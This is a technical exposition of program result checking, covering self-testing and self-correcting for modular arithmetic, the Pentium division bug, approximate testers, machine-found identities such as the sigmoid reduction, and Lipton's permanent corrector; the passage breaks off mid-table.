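With 44 calls, the user gets an answer that is wrong less than twice in a million attempts, even for a pair on which $P$ is always wrong.

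A program with a higher error rate needs more trials. The version in Warmbrand allows an error rate of up to 1/16, which leaves each trial right with probability at least 3/4. It uses $12\ln(1/\beta)$ trials to bring the failure probability down to $\beta$, so a failure probability of one in a million takes 166 trials, or 664 calls. At an error rate of 1/8, the bound $4e$ on the chance that a trial is wrong reaches one half, and more trials are no longer guaranteed to make the majority vote reliable.

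The same method corrects programs that multiply ordinary integers, such as the 64-bit multiplication program discussed at the start. The corrector splits $n$-bit numbers modulo $2^n$, so $x_1 + x_2$ is either $x$ or $x + 2^n$. It adds the four products as before, then subtracts the terms that come from any extra $2^n$. In binary, these terms are shifted copies of $x$, $y$ and 1, so computing them requires no multiplication.

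### Why every call must be random

Splitting both factors makes each call to $P$ use a uniformly random pair of inputs. Since the product is linear in $x$ for a fixed $y$, splitting only $x$ and computing $P(x_1, y) + P(x_2, y)$ would take two calls per trial instead of four. But both calls would use the same $y$, and $P$ could be wrong for every $x$ at that $y$ even if it is right on most pairs.

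Suppose, however, that $P$ is correct for 99% of the values of $y$ and returns $x(y+1)$ for the rest. Its error rate over random pairs is about 1%. If the user's $y$ is one of the bad values, every trial of the two-call corrector gives

$$x_1(y+1) + x_2(y+1) = x(y+1).$$

All the trials give the same wrong answer, so running more of them only makes the result look more reliable. The error rate is an average over all pairs, but the two-call corrector draws only pairs whose second argument is the user's $y$, and the program may be wrong on all of those. The four-call corrector always uses $y_1$ or $y_2$ as the second argument. Each is bad with probability 1%, so for this program a trial goes wrong at most 2% of the time.

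The corrector doesn't randomize the modulus, so it can't fix a program that fails for the user's modulus, even if the program works for nearly all others. Correction therefore depends on the program's error rate for that modulus.

Users may also have the wrong distribution in mind when they say that a program is usually right. A 64-bit multiplication program might be correct only when both factors are below $2^{32}$. Someone who multiplies only such small numbers will never see a mistake. But only one in $2^{64}$ of all pairs is that small, so the corrector would replace this user's correct answers with wrong ones.

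### Functions that allow correction

Both correctors use a *random self-reduction*, a way to compute a function $f$ on any input $x$ from its values on random inputs. These inputs may depend on one another and may together reveal $x$, but each one alone must follow the distribution under which $P$ has a low error rate. Combining the values must also be easy compared with computing $f$. Warmbrand lists modular exponentiation, matrix multiplication and polynomial multiplication among the functions with such correctors.

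Correcting a discrete logarithm takes only one call to the program per attempt. Let $p$ be a prime and $g$ a number whose powers give every nonzero remainder modulo $p$. The discrete logarithm of $x$ is the exponent $a$ for which $g^a = x$. The corrector picks a random exponent $b$, calls the program on $x g^b$, and subtracts $b$ from the answer modulo $p-1$. The input $x g^b$ is uniformly random among the nonzero remainders. The user can check the result by raising $g$ to that power and comparing with $x$, so no majority vote is necessary. Even if the program is right on only 1% of inputs, the corrector finds the logarithm in about 100 attempts on average. So discrete logarithms modulo a given prime can't be hard for a few inputs and easy for the others.

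If *one-way permutations* exist, some problems have a checker but no self-corrector. A one-way permutation is a rearrangement of the $n$-bit strings that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, prove this with a problem that is trivial on most inputs and hard on the rest. Each input has three parts of $n$ bits. The answer is "no" if the last part contains a 1, and otherwise it is one bit of information about the reversed permutation.

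A program that returns "no" in the trivial cases and "yes" in all the others is wrong on fewer than one in $2^n$ inputs, without solving the hard question. A self-corrector for this program would have to solve that question itself, and anyone could then use it to invert the permutation. A low error rate is useful only if answers on the easy inputs help to find answers on the hard ones.

### Testing without right answers

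To find out whether a program is good enough for the corrector, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld use the *linearity test*. One round draws $x$ and $y$ at random and checks whether

$$P(x) + P(y) = P(x+y).$$

Let $\delta$ be the probability that a round fails, which is 0 if $P$ is correct. If $P$ differs from a linear function on a fraction $\tau$ of inputs, a round fails with probability at most $3\tau$, because the round calls $P$ three times, each time on a uniform input. It is harder to determine whether a program that seldom fails, and so satisfies most of the equations, must be close to a linear function.

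For small enough $\delta$ it can't. In the sharpest general version, which Ben Or, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004), in *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to Their Self-Convolutions*, prove for all finite groups, the condition is $\delta < 2/9$. Some linear function then agrees with $P$ on all but a fraction $\tau$ of inputs, where $\tau$ is at most the smaller solution of

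$$3t - 6t^2 = \delta.$$

This is always less than $\delta/2$, and close to $\delta/3$ when $\delta$ is small. For $\delta = 3\%$ it is 1.02%.

A program with $\delta \geq 3\%$ passes 454 rounds in a row with probability below one in a million. So 454 clean rounds, or 1,362 calls, are good evidence that $P$ is within about 1% of a linear function. The number of rounds needed doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, so 2,048-bit inputs need no more than 64-bit ones. According to *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024), a number of rounds proportional to $1/\tau$ is enough to detect a function at distance $\tau$ from linear, and no test can use fewer queries, up to a constant factor.

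### The proof by majority vote

The proof constructs the linear function by correcting $P$. For each $a$, let $g(a)$ be the most common value of $P(a+x) - P(x)$ over all $x$. This is the answer the self-corrector would give after unlimited trials.

1. **The votes for each $a$ mostly agree.** Two random voters $x$ and $y$ agree exactly when $P(a+x) - P(a+y) = P(x) - P(y)$. Each side equals $P(x-y)$ with probability $1-\delta$, because each of these equations is a random round of the linearity test. The voters therefore agree with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, which is more than 5/9. The chance that two voters agree can't exceed the share of the most common vote, so $g(a)$ has a majority. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of voters who dissent from it. Two voters agree with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which gives $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) \leq \delta < 2/9$.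 Since $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac29$, fewer than a third of the voters dissent.

2. **The function $g$ is exactly linear.** For any $a$ and $b$, consider the equations
$$g(a) = P(a+y) - P(y),$$
$$g(b) = P(y) - P(y-b),$$
$$g(a+b) = P(a+y) - P(y-b).$$
Each fails for fewer than a third of the values of $y$, so at least one $y$ satisfies all three. Adding the first two for that $y$ gives $g(a) + g(b) = g(a+b)$. There is no $y$ in this equation, so it holds with certainty.

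3. **The function $g$ is close to $P$.** If $P$ and $g$ differ at $a$, then a random vote $P(a+x) - P(x)$ must differ from $P(a)$ or from $g(a)$. On average, the former happens with probability $\delta$ and the latter with probability below 1/3, so $P$ and $g$ differ on fewer than 5/9 of inputs. To sharpen this, let $\tau$ be the fraction on which they differ. A round certainly fails if exactly one of its three values departs from $g$, and this has probability at least $3\tau - 6\tau^2$. Together with the earlier bounds, that limits $\tau$ to the smaller solution of the equation above.

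Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's first proof was weaker and more complicated. They never published it, because Don Coppersmith found the voting argument in time for them to publish that instead. A 2004 paper by Ben Or and colleagues belatedly gives the separate account they had promised.

### Where the constant stops

Coppersmith also showed that 2/9 can't be raised for groups in general. One of his examples takes remainders modulo a multiple of 3 as inputs and ordinary integers as outputs:

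$$P(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \equiv 1 \pmod 3,\\ 0 & \text{if } x \equiv 0 \pmod 3,\\ -1 & \text{if } x \equiv 2 \pmod 3.\end{cases}$$

A round fails only if $x$ and $y$ both leave remainder 1, because $1 + 1 \neq -1$, or both leave remainder 2, because $-1 - 1 \neq 1$. These are two of the nine possible combinations of remainders. The only linear function between these groups is zero everywhere, and $P$ agrees with it on only a third of inputs.

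A more extreme variant in Ben Or and colleagues divides a number modulo $3^k$ by 3, rounds to the nearest integer and gives the result modulo $3^{k-1}$. The rounding errors usually cancel, but 4/3 rounds to 1 and 8/3 rounds to 3, so the test round with $x = y = 4$ fails. Again exactly 2/9 of test rounds fail, yet every linear function agrees with this one on only three inputs, out of 59,049 when $k = 10$.

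So the distance can jump from under a quarter to nearly one as the failure rate $\delta$ reaches 2/9. The test still detects such functions, since 2/9 is a high failure rate. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, gives a single bound for near and far functions. A function at distance $\tau$ from linear fails a round with probability at least $\min(0.5\tau, 0.1666)$. There is no jump for functions from bit strings to a single bit. Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Sublinear Algorithms, Lecture 18*, proves that they fail with probability at least $\tau$ for every $\tau$.

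### Which linear function?

A program that returns 0 for every product passes every round of the linearity test, and so does one that returns $2xy$. The test shows only that $P$ is close to some linear function, and modulo $n$ there is one such function for each possible multiplier.

All of them are determined by their value at 1, since $g(2) = g(1) + g(1)$ and so on. The obvious remedy is to check that $P(1, y) = y$. But a program could return $y$ in this one case and 0 in all others, and a program that is right everywhere except at 1 would fail. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's *neighbour test* instead draws $z$ and $y$ at random and checks whether

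$$P(z+1, y) = P(z, y) + y.$$

In effect, it applies the self-corrector to the input 1. Suppose that for a given $y$, $P$ is within $\tau$ of a linear function $g$. Then $P(z+1,y) - P(z,y)$ equals $g(1)$ with probability at least $1 - 2\tau$. If $g(1)$ isn't $y$, nearly every round with that $y$ fails, so a few hundred rounds are enough.

Integer multiplication doesn't need the neighbour test. Its linearity test adds $y \cdot 2^n$ whenever $x_1 + x_2$ overflows, so a program that returns 0 for everything fails nearly half of all rounds. If a program satisfied the test's equation on all inputs, the difference between its answers and the true products would be a linear function from a finite group to the integers. The only such function is zero, because adding any element of a finite group to itself enough times gives 0, but adding a nonzero integer to itself never does.

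### The cost of a complete checker

For multiplication modulo $n$, the full self-tester in Warmbrand runs $1152\ln(4/\beta)$ linearity rounds and fails the program if more than 1/144 of them fail. It then runs $32\ln(4/\beta)$ neighbour rounds and fails the program if more than 1/4 of those fail. Each round draws a new $y$. The tester passes programs with an error rate of at most 1/864 and fails those with an error rate of 1/16 or more, each with probability at least $1-\beta$. The first figure is 1/864 because each linearity round calls the program three times, so a program with that error rate fails a round with probability at most $3/864 = 1/288$, half the limit of 1/144.

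These thresholds make the tester more practical than a rule that rejects after a single failure. A program with an error rate of 0.1% is easy to correct, but it would complete 454 rounds without a failure only about a quarter of the time.

When $\beta$ is one in a million, the tester makes about 53,500 calls. The corrector, which tolerates error rates up to 1/16, then makes 664 calls for each product. Running both and comparing the corrected product with $P(x,y)$ gives a checker. If the program is a fixed function, the user has to run the tester only once per modulus and can use the corrected product whether or not it matches $P(x,y)$.

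The trusted code only draws random numbers, adds, subtracts and compares. It reduces sums modulo $n$ with a single subtraction. Its running time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, more slowly than that of any known multiplication method. However, the constant number of calls is 664 here, which is a lot for one product. A program with a lower error rate needs far fewer calls to correct. If the error rate is one in a billion, a single trial of four calls is wrong at most four times in a billion. But certifying such a rate by self-testing would take billions of rounds, since the number of rounds grows with $1/e$. Testing for a moderate error rate and using the majority vote to correct the remaining errors takes far less computation.

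### Libraries of programs

In modular exponentiation, the corrector has to multiply. For a prime $p$ and a base $a$ that $p$ doesn't divide, the power $a^b$ depends only on $b$ modulo $p-1$. The corrector can therefore split the exponent at random into $b_1 + b_2$ and the base into $a_1a_2$, and use

$$a^b = a_1^{b_1}\, a_1^{b_2}\, a_2^{b_1}\, a_2^{b_2} \pmod p.$$

This takes four calls to the exponentiation program and three multiplications. If the user doesn't trust the multiplication program either, they can correct it first with the four-call method, which requires only addition. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld called such a collection of programs a *library*. All of its programs may be faulty, and the user tests and corrects each one using other programs in the library and operations simple enough to trust. They also used libraries for matrix functions, where the corrector for a determinant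 calls a program for matrix products.

If both programs have an error rate of 1%, the four exponentiations spoil a trial with probability at most 4%. The three corrected products take 132 calls to the multiplication program and add about 5 in a million to this bound, or 1.6 in a million each. The bound holds even if the programs share a bug, because adding failure probabilities doesn't require the failures to be independent.

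### Programs that remember their queries

All of these guarantees hold only if the set of wrong inputs is fixed before the user makes the random choices. If the user announced the random splits for 11 trials in advance, a malicious programmer could deliver a program that was wrong on only those 44 pairs. Its error rate would be practically zero, so the self-tester would pass it, but every trial would go wrong.

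A program that stores its earlier queries can do the same without any announcement. Suppose a program is written to make the corrector for $f(x) = 37x \bmod 101$ return a wrong answer for 5. It compares each query with the previous one and adds 1 to its answer if they differ by 5. When the corrector asks for $f(60)$ and then $f(65)$, it receives 99 and 83, and computes 85 instead of 84. Every trial gives 85, whatever $r$ is, so the vote is unanimous. With a 64-bit modulus, two random queries would almost never differ by exactly 5, and the program would pass the self-test. The four-call corrector for products is no safer, because a program that receives both $x_1$ and $x_2$ can add them to recover $x$.

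Such a program can also defeat the self-tester directly. It returns random numbers for $x$ and $y$, then returns their sum for $x+y$. In the neighbour test, it answers the query for $z+1$ by adding $y$ to its answer for $z$. It passes every round, although nearly all its answers are wrong. Changing the order of the queries doesn't help, because any two of the three answers determine the third.

The definitions exclude this behaviour by assuming that $P$ is a fixed function, which Mori and Itoh call a *static* program. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats *adaptive* programs, whose answers may depend on earlier queries, as a separate problem.

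A user who runs the program on their own machine can make it static by restarting it from the same saved state before each call. If it runs on someone else's server, they might send the queries of each trial to different copies of the program that can't communicate. Each copy then receives only uniformly random inputs, whatever $x$ is, so its errors can't be targeted at a particular $x$. The copies could still be accurate for the first 60,000 calls and often wrong afterwards, so the user would have to mix test rounds and corrections in a random order. This method depends on the copies being unable to communicate, which is hard to verify if one company runs them all.

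*Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) studies linearity testing against an adversary that watches the queries and can erase or corrupt up to $t$ values of the function after each one. The standard test fails even for $t = 1$, because the adversary can spoil the value at $x+y$ after the tester queries $x$ and $y$. A tester can prevent this by making its last query hard to predict. It can form about $2^k$ different sums from $k$ random inputs, which is more than the adversary can spoil in time if $k$ is somewhat larger than $\log_2 t$. The paper's test needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\tau + \log t$ to detect a function at distance $\tau$ from linear, and the paper proves this optimal. A server that computes each answer only after the query arrives is not limited to $t$ changes, and could still make its last answer fit the earlier ones.

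## Floating-point functions: the Pentium division fault and identities found by machine

Modular arithmetic gives exact answers, but computers do most scientific work with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. The usual double-precision format keeps 53 significant binary digits, and the standard requires division to return the number in that format closest to the true quotient. In 1994, users of Intel's new Pentium processor discovered that some of its quotients were wrong from the fifth significant decimal digit on.

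### Five missing table entries

The Pentium divides using SRT, a variant of base-4 long division named after its three inventors. Let $d$ be the divisor and $p$ the remainder still to be divided. At each step, the chip picks a digit $q$ from $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2$ and replaces $p$ by $4(p - qd)$. A negative digit can make up for an earlier digit that was slightly too large, so the chip doesn't need the exact digit each time and can look one up in a table using only the first few bits of $p$ and $d$.

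The digits can make up for only so much. Even if every remaining digit is 2, they account for

$$2d\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac83 d,$$

so $p$ must stay between $-\tfrac83 d$ and $\tfrac83 d$. When $p$ is just below the upper limit, the digit must be 2. In five such places the table contained 0. The chip then subtracts nothing, and the next $p$ is nearly four times the limit. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, stresses that the algorithm can't recover from this, although many people believed that its spare digits could correct any mistake.

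Intel blamed a script that left out a few entries when it copied the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this, based on the transistor pattern of a faulty chip under a microscope. The pattern shows 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. They lie along a boundary line that Intel had set too low, so the error looks more like a mistake in the mathematics than in the copying.

### Rare errors and how people found them

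Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the error rate at one in nine billion for random double-precision operands. This is much lower than the share of bad entries in the table, five in 2,048, because the chip seldom reaches them. Edelman proves that it can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only after an unlikely run of bits. The divisor, scaled to lie between 1 and 2, must also be less than 1/1024 below 18/16, 21/16, 24/16, 27/16 or 30/16. These five bands contain about 0.5% of divisors, and most dividends don't trigger the error even with those divisors.

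The operands in real programs aren't random, though. Pratt wrote a program that started from the number 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided its own results. It hit the fault 12 times in about 50 million divisions, or once in four million. He then took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by another. About one quotient in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth. For example, the chip gave 0.333329 for 4.999999/14.999999, where the right answer is 0.33333329. The divisor is 8 × 1.874999875, just below 8 × 30/16.

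Intel found the fault in its own tests in the spring or summer of 1994, after the chip had gone on sale. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found it independently while adding up reciprocals of twin primes. According to PVS-Studio, a company that makes bug-finding software, he noticed inconsistent results in June and spent months ruling out other causes before he made the fault public at the end of October. *Undocumented Corner*, a column in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, reports that Andreas Kaiser then tested about 25 billion random reciprocals in a day and found 23 that failed. Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware, used such failures to work out how the divider must operate. *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (Coe 1994) reported a much larger error, in 4195835/3145727.

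Intel estimated that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years. At one error in nine billion divisions, that estimate implies about 900 divisions a day. IBM estimated one error every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of 475 million dollars.

Random testing could have exposed the fault, provided the tester had a way to recognize a wrong quotient. By the $3/N$ rule, 27 billion random divisions have a 95% chance of including an error, and at the speed Pratt gives, the chip can do them in less than four hours. Pratt argues that tests designed to exercise every part of the chip didn't help because nobody writes a test for table entries they believe the chip can't reach. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that the large test suite for the mathematics program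 Mathematica never hit the fault by chance.

### Checking each quotient by multiplication

Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium Division Bug*, proposed that processors check their own arithmetic as they run. Division is easy to check by multiplication. If $Q$ is the computed value of $N/D$, then $QD$ should equal $N$, apart from rounding.

For $N = 4195835$ and $D = 3145727$, the faulty chip returns $Q = 1.333739068902$. Multiplying back gives 4195579, which is 256 too low. Rounding can't explain this. A correctly rounded quotient has a relative error of at most $2^{-53}$, and rounding the product can add as much again. The checker should therefore accept if

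$$|N - QD| \le 2^{-52}|N|,$$

which is a little under $10^{-9}$ here. The actual discrepancy is more than 200 billion times larger.

When the check fails, the corrector multiplies both operands by the same random factor $r$ and divides again, since $rN/rD = N/D$. With $r = 1.375$, the chip divides 5769273.125 by 4325374.625. The scaled divisor is far from the dangerous bands, and the chip returns 1.333820449136, which passes the check. A factor of 1.25 would have been a poor choice because it moves this divisor from the band just below 24/16 to the one just below 30/16. But if $r$ is uniform between 1 and 2, the new divisor falls in one of the five bands at most 1% of the time. The corrector can check each new quotient by multiplication, so it stops at the first one that passes and needs no majority vote.

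This 1% bound depends on knowing which operands make the Pentium fail. A low error rate alone doesn't imply it, because the pairs $(rN, rD)$ all have the same quotient and so aren't random among all pairs of operands. A divider that failed whenever the quotient was near 1.3338 would fail for every $r$. The multiplication check would still catch the errors, but rescaling would never produce a right answer.

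Coe, Mathisen and Moler, in *A New Hardware/Software Pentium FDIV Workaround*, used a fixed factor instead. Their software examined the divisor before dividing and, if it was in a dangerous band, multiplied both operands by 15/16. This takes less computation and avoids this fault completely. Blum and Wasserman's method also covers faults that nobody has diagnosed, including damage that occurs during the chip's life. Their method relies on the multiplier, but they also specified a checker and corrector for that.

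A checker built into a processor has little time to generate random numbers. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggest preparing and storing them in advance. For division, the chip could keep a list of scale factors. This works against a fixed fault, but if the chip keeps reusing a short list, an operand pair that fails for every factor on it would always fail.

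### When the right answer is only approximate

The tolerance in the division check is easy to set because a single multiplication reverses a division. Self-testers and self-correctors, however, combine several answers, each with its own rounding error. If every value of $P$ is within $\epsilon$ of a linear function, then $P(x+y)$ and $P(x) + P(y)$ can differ by up to $3\epsilon$, so a tester that requires exact equality would reject nearly every good program. The corrector from the previous section, which computes $f(x)$ as $P(x+r) - P(r)$, can be wrong by up to $2\epsilon$.

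Voting also has to change, from taking the most common answer to taking the median. Five trials might return 2.0001, 1.9998, 2.0003, 7.4102 and 2.0000. No value occurs twice, but the median is 2.0001. If more than half of the trials are within the tolerance, the median is too, because fewer than half can be too high and fewer than half too low.

The uniformly random queries that the corrector relies on modulo $n$ are harder to replace, because the real line has no uniform distribution. If $r$ is uniform between $-n$ and $n$, then $x + r$ is uniform between $x - n$ and $x + n$, and a fraction $|x|/2n$ of that interval lies outside the range where the user knows the program's error rate. One remedy is to choose $n$ much larger than $|x|$. For $|x| = 1$ and $n = 100$, at most 0.5% of the queries fall outside.

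But a large $r$ makes the rounding error worse. The corrector then subtracts two values that may be 100 times as large as the answer, with rounding errors that are also 100 times as large, so in this example it could lose about two decimal digits.

### What approximate testers can guarantee

Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, built the first approximate testers and correctors, for linear functions, logarithms and floating-point exponentiation. They still assumed a domain like the remainders modulo $n$, in which adding two inputs always gives another valid input. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld removed this assumption for linear functions, polynomials and functions with an addition theorem, meaning a formula for $f(x+y)$ in terms of $f(x)$ and $f(y)$.

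Their proofs have two stages. As in the exact case, the first constructs a function $g$ from the program's answers, now by taking medians, and shows that $g$ is close to the program. In the exact case, $g$ is then perfectly linear. Here it satisfies the equation only approximately, so a second stage must show that an approximately linear function is close to an exactly linear one. This property is called *stability*, and Donald Hyers proved it in 1941 for functions on an unbounded domain. Suppose that for all $x$ and $y$,

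$$|g(x+y) - g(x) - g(y)| \le \beta.$$

Setting $y = x$ and dividing by 2 shows that $g(2x)/2$ is within $\beta/2$ of $g(x)$. In the same way, $g(4x)/4$ is within $\beta/4$ of $g(2x)/2$, and so on. The values $g(2^m x)/2^m$ therefore approach a limit $T(x)$, and

$$|g(x) - T(x)| \le \frac\beta2 + \frac\beta4 + \frac\beta8 + \cdots = \beta.$$

If we apply the original inequality at $2^m x$ and $2^m y$ and divide by $2^m$, the error is at most $\beta/2^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows, so $T$ is exactly linear. The small errors therefore can't build up into a large departure from a straight line.

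A real program has a largest input, so we cannot keep doubling $x$. In *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, Kiwi, Magniez and Santha avoid this problem by extending $g$ beyond its domain. This shows that if $g$ is defined on the integers from $-2n$ to $2n$ and satisfies the inequality for all $x$ and $y$ between $-n$ and $n$, then the line through the origin and $(n, g(n))$ is within $2\beta$ of $g$ between $-n$ and $n$.

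They also allow the tolerance to grow with the input. A fixed tolerance suits few numerical programs. If it is small, the tester fails good programs whose rounding errors grow with the input, and if it is large, the tester passes programs that are badly wrong on small inputs. Kiwi and colleagues prove stability for tolerances proportional to $|x|^p + |y|^p$ with $p$ below 1. At $p = 1$ it breaks down. The function $f(x) = x\log_2(x+1)$, extended symmetrically to negative $x$, satisfies

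$$|f(x+y) - f(x) - f(y)| \le |x| + |y|$$

for all integers. But its slope from the origin, $f(x)/x$, is 1 at $x = 1$, 10 at $x = 1023$ and 20 at $x = 1048575$, so no straight line stays close to it. The case $p = 1$ is important because the rounding error of a linear function in floating-point arithmetic is proportional to the input. Magniez later found a way to test with relative error for functions that are linear in each variable.

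The guarantees are also much weaker than in exact arithmetic. Suppose the test uses a constant tolerance $\beta$, draws $x$ and $y$ between $-4n$ and $4n$, and fails with probability at most $\delta/384$. Kiwi and colleagues prove that the program is then within $34\beta$ of a linear function on all but a fraction $\delta/6$ of the inputs between $-n$ and $n$. To keep this fraction to 1%, the failure rate must be at most 1 in 6,400. Confirming that rate with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error takes about 88,000 rounds without a failure, compared with 454 in the exact case. These constants are only those required by the proof, and real programs may well do better.

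### Searching for identities automatically

All these methods need an identity that relates $f(x)$ to its values at random points. Until recently, people derived such random self-reductions by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, present Bitween, a program that searches for them. The basic version works as follows:

1. Draw random $x$ and $r$, usually between $-10$ and 10, and run the program at $x$, $r$, $x+r$, $x-r$ and $xr$.
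2. Form all products of up to two or three of the resulting values. Five values give 21 terms up to degree 2, counting the constant, or 56 up to degree 3.
3. Use linear regression to write one of the values as a weighted sum of these terms. Drop the terms with small weights and fit again until the set of terms stops changing.
4. Round the remaining weights to simple fractions and give the identity to SymPy, a computer algebra program, which tries to simplify the difference between its two sides to zero.

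Step 3 is linear even if the identity isn't, because the regression treats each product as a separate quantity. The search takes five seconds per function on average, but it can find only identities that use the five fixed points. In the second version, a language model proposes other points and terms. The model can call the regression to look for an identity among them and SymPy to verify an identity. When an identity fails, SymPy returns the simplified difference between its two sides, and the model can often subtract this difference to get an identity that holds.

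Erata and colleagues tested regression and the agent on 80 functions from scientific computing and machine learning. Regression found at least one reduction for 43 of them, and the agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, found one for 64. Regression found nothing for $e^{x^2}$, because the useful point is $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. The agent proposed that point and obtained $f(x)f(y) = f(\sqrt{x^2+y^2})$. SymPy made the model's output much more reliable: 172 of the 711 identities it returned without the tools failed verification, compared with 26 of 1,654 with them.

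Not every verified identity is useful for self-correction. The agent's list for the logarithm includes $f(x^n) = n f(x)$, but for a fixed $n$, $x$ determines $x^n$, so if the program is wrong at $x^n$, trying again doesn't help. Erata and colleagues filtered the results by hand and acknowledge that some unsuitable identities may remain.

### The identity for the sigmoid

The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a function common in neural networks, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Bitween's regression found what Erata and colleagues believe is its first known random self-reduction. With $a$ for $\sigma(r)$ and $b$ for $\sigma(x+r)$, it amounts to

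$$\sigma(x) = \frac{b(1-a)}{a + b - 2ab}.$$

The identity is easy to prove once found. The ratio $\sigma(x)/(1-\sigma(x))$ equals $e^x$, and $e^{x+r} = e^x e^r$. Writing the second equation in terms of $\sigma$ and solving for $\sigma(x)$ gives the identity.

If $x = \ln 2$ and $r = \ln 3$, then $a = 3/4$, and since $x + r = \ln 6$, $b = 6/7$. The numerator is $\tfrac67 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac{6}{28}$ and the denominator is $\tfrac{21}{28} + \tfrac{24}{28} - \tfrac{36}{28} = \tfrac{9}{28}$. Their ratio is $2/3$, which is $\sigma(\ln 2)$.

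Other values of $r$ can magnify rounding errors. For $x = 1$ and $r = 8$, the program's answers to four decimals would be 0.9997 for $\sigma(8)$ and 0.9999 for $\sigma(9)$, each off by less than 0.00004. The identity then gives 0.750 for $\sigma(1)$, which is actually 0.731. Both answers are so close to 1 that the result depends almost entirely on their last digit.

### Before and after verification

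An identity that Bitween has fitted but not verified is only a pattern in the program's outputs. The experiments used 30 samples and held back six of them for testing. An identity that holds at all six points could still fail on up to 39% of inputs, by the same 95% bound as for ordinary tests. Of the 133 identities that regression returned, 46 failed verification, though some of these may be true identities that SymPy failed to simplify. Because the samples come from the program, a fitted identity may also reproduce the program's mistakes.

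Once SymPy has reduced the difference to zero, the identity holds for the mathematical function wherever both sides are defined, but the program may still compute a different function that satisfies the same identity. For example, a program that returns 1/2 for every input satisfies the sigmoid identity, and so does one that computes $\sigma(3x)$. As with linear functions, a tester has to check separately which of the functions satisfying the identity the program computes. It also needs a stability proof before it can conclude that a program that nearly satisfies the identity is close to any of these functions.

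Verification doesn't make the queries uniformly random either. Erata and colleagues' example program computes the sigmoid from the first 30 terms of the series for $e^{-x}$. It is accurate over most of the range from $-10$ to 10, but at $x = 10$ it returns about 1.003, although the sigmoid never exceeds 1. To correct that value with $r$ drawn from the same range, the corrector runs the program at $10 + r$, which is above 10 half of the time. The program's errors grow quickly there, and at 20 it returns almost 0 instead of almost 1. Half of the trials are therefore wrong, so the median is unreliable. Drawing $r$ between $-10$ and 0 keeps every query within the range. With $r = -8$, for instance, the program is accurate at both $-8$ and 2, and the identity gives the correct value of $\sigma(10)$, 0.99995.

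## The permanent: how polynomial interpolation led to checkers for very hard problems

Each corrector so far has needed an identity suited to its function, which a person or a program such as Bitween had to find. All polynomials share an identity, because the values of a polynomial of degree $d$ at any $d+1$ points determine its value everywhere else. In 1988 Richard Lipton used this fact to correct programs for the permanent, a function that nobody knows how to compute quickly. Within two years, the idea led to checkers for problems that are probably much harder still.

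### A sum that looks like the determinant

The *permanent* of an $n \times n$ matrix $A$ is

$$\operatorname{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} a_{1,\sigma(1)}\, a_{2,\sigma(2)} \cdots a_{n,\sigma(n)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs through the $n!$ ways to take one entry from each row without using a column twice. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ it is $ad + bc$, so the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent $4 + 6 = 10$. The determinant is the same sum except that half of the products have a minus sign, and for this matrix it is $4 - 6 = -2$. If the entries are all 0 or 1, the permanent counts matchings. With a row for each worker, a column for each job and a 1 wherever the worker can do the job, it is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

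The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so a program can use this to turn most of the entries into zeros and finish in about $n^3$ steps. The same operation changes the permanent, and the best known exact methods take about $2^n$ steps. Rao (2020), in *Lecture 14*, notes that any satisfiability question can be translated into a permanent, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the permanent would prove that P = NP. The permanent is also as hard as any function in #P, the class of functions that count the certificates of an NP problem.

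### Lipton's corrector

Take all entries modulo a prime $p$ larger than $n+1$. To find $\operatorname{perm}(A)$ with a program that is right on most matrices, the corrector draws a matrix $R$ with uniformly random entries and considers

$$f(t) = \operatorname{perm}(A + tR).$$

Each product in the permanent has $n$ factors of the form $a + tr$, so $f$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, and $f(0)$ is the answer. The corrector runs the program on $A+R$, $A+2R$ and so on up to $A+(n+1)R$, and interpolates:

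$$f(0) = \sum_{t=1}^{n+1} (-1)^{t+1}\binom{n+1}{t} f(t).$$

For any nonzero $t$, multiplying by $t$ only rearranges the remainders modulo $p$. So $tR$ is uniformly random, and so is $A + tR$, whatever $A$ is. If the program has error rate $e$ on uniform matrices, the chance that any of the $n+1$ calls goes wrong is at most $(n+1)e$. To make a trial succeed with probability at least 2/3, the error rate must therefore be at most

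$$e \le \frac{1}{3(n+1)}.$$

Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) modulo 11, and let $R$ have rows (5, 7) and (2, 8). The three queries are:

| $t$ | Rows of $A + tR$ modulo 11 | Permanent modulo 11 |
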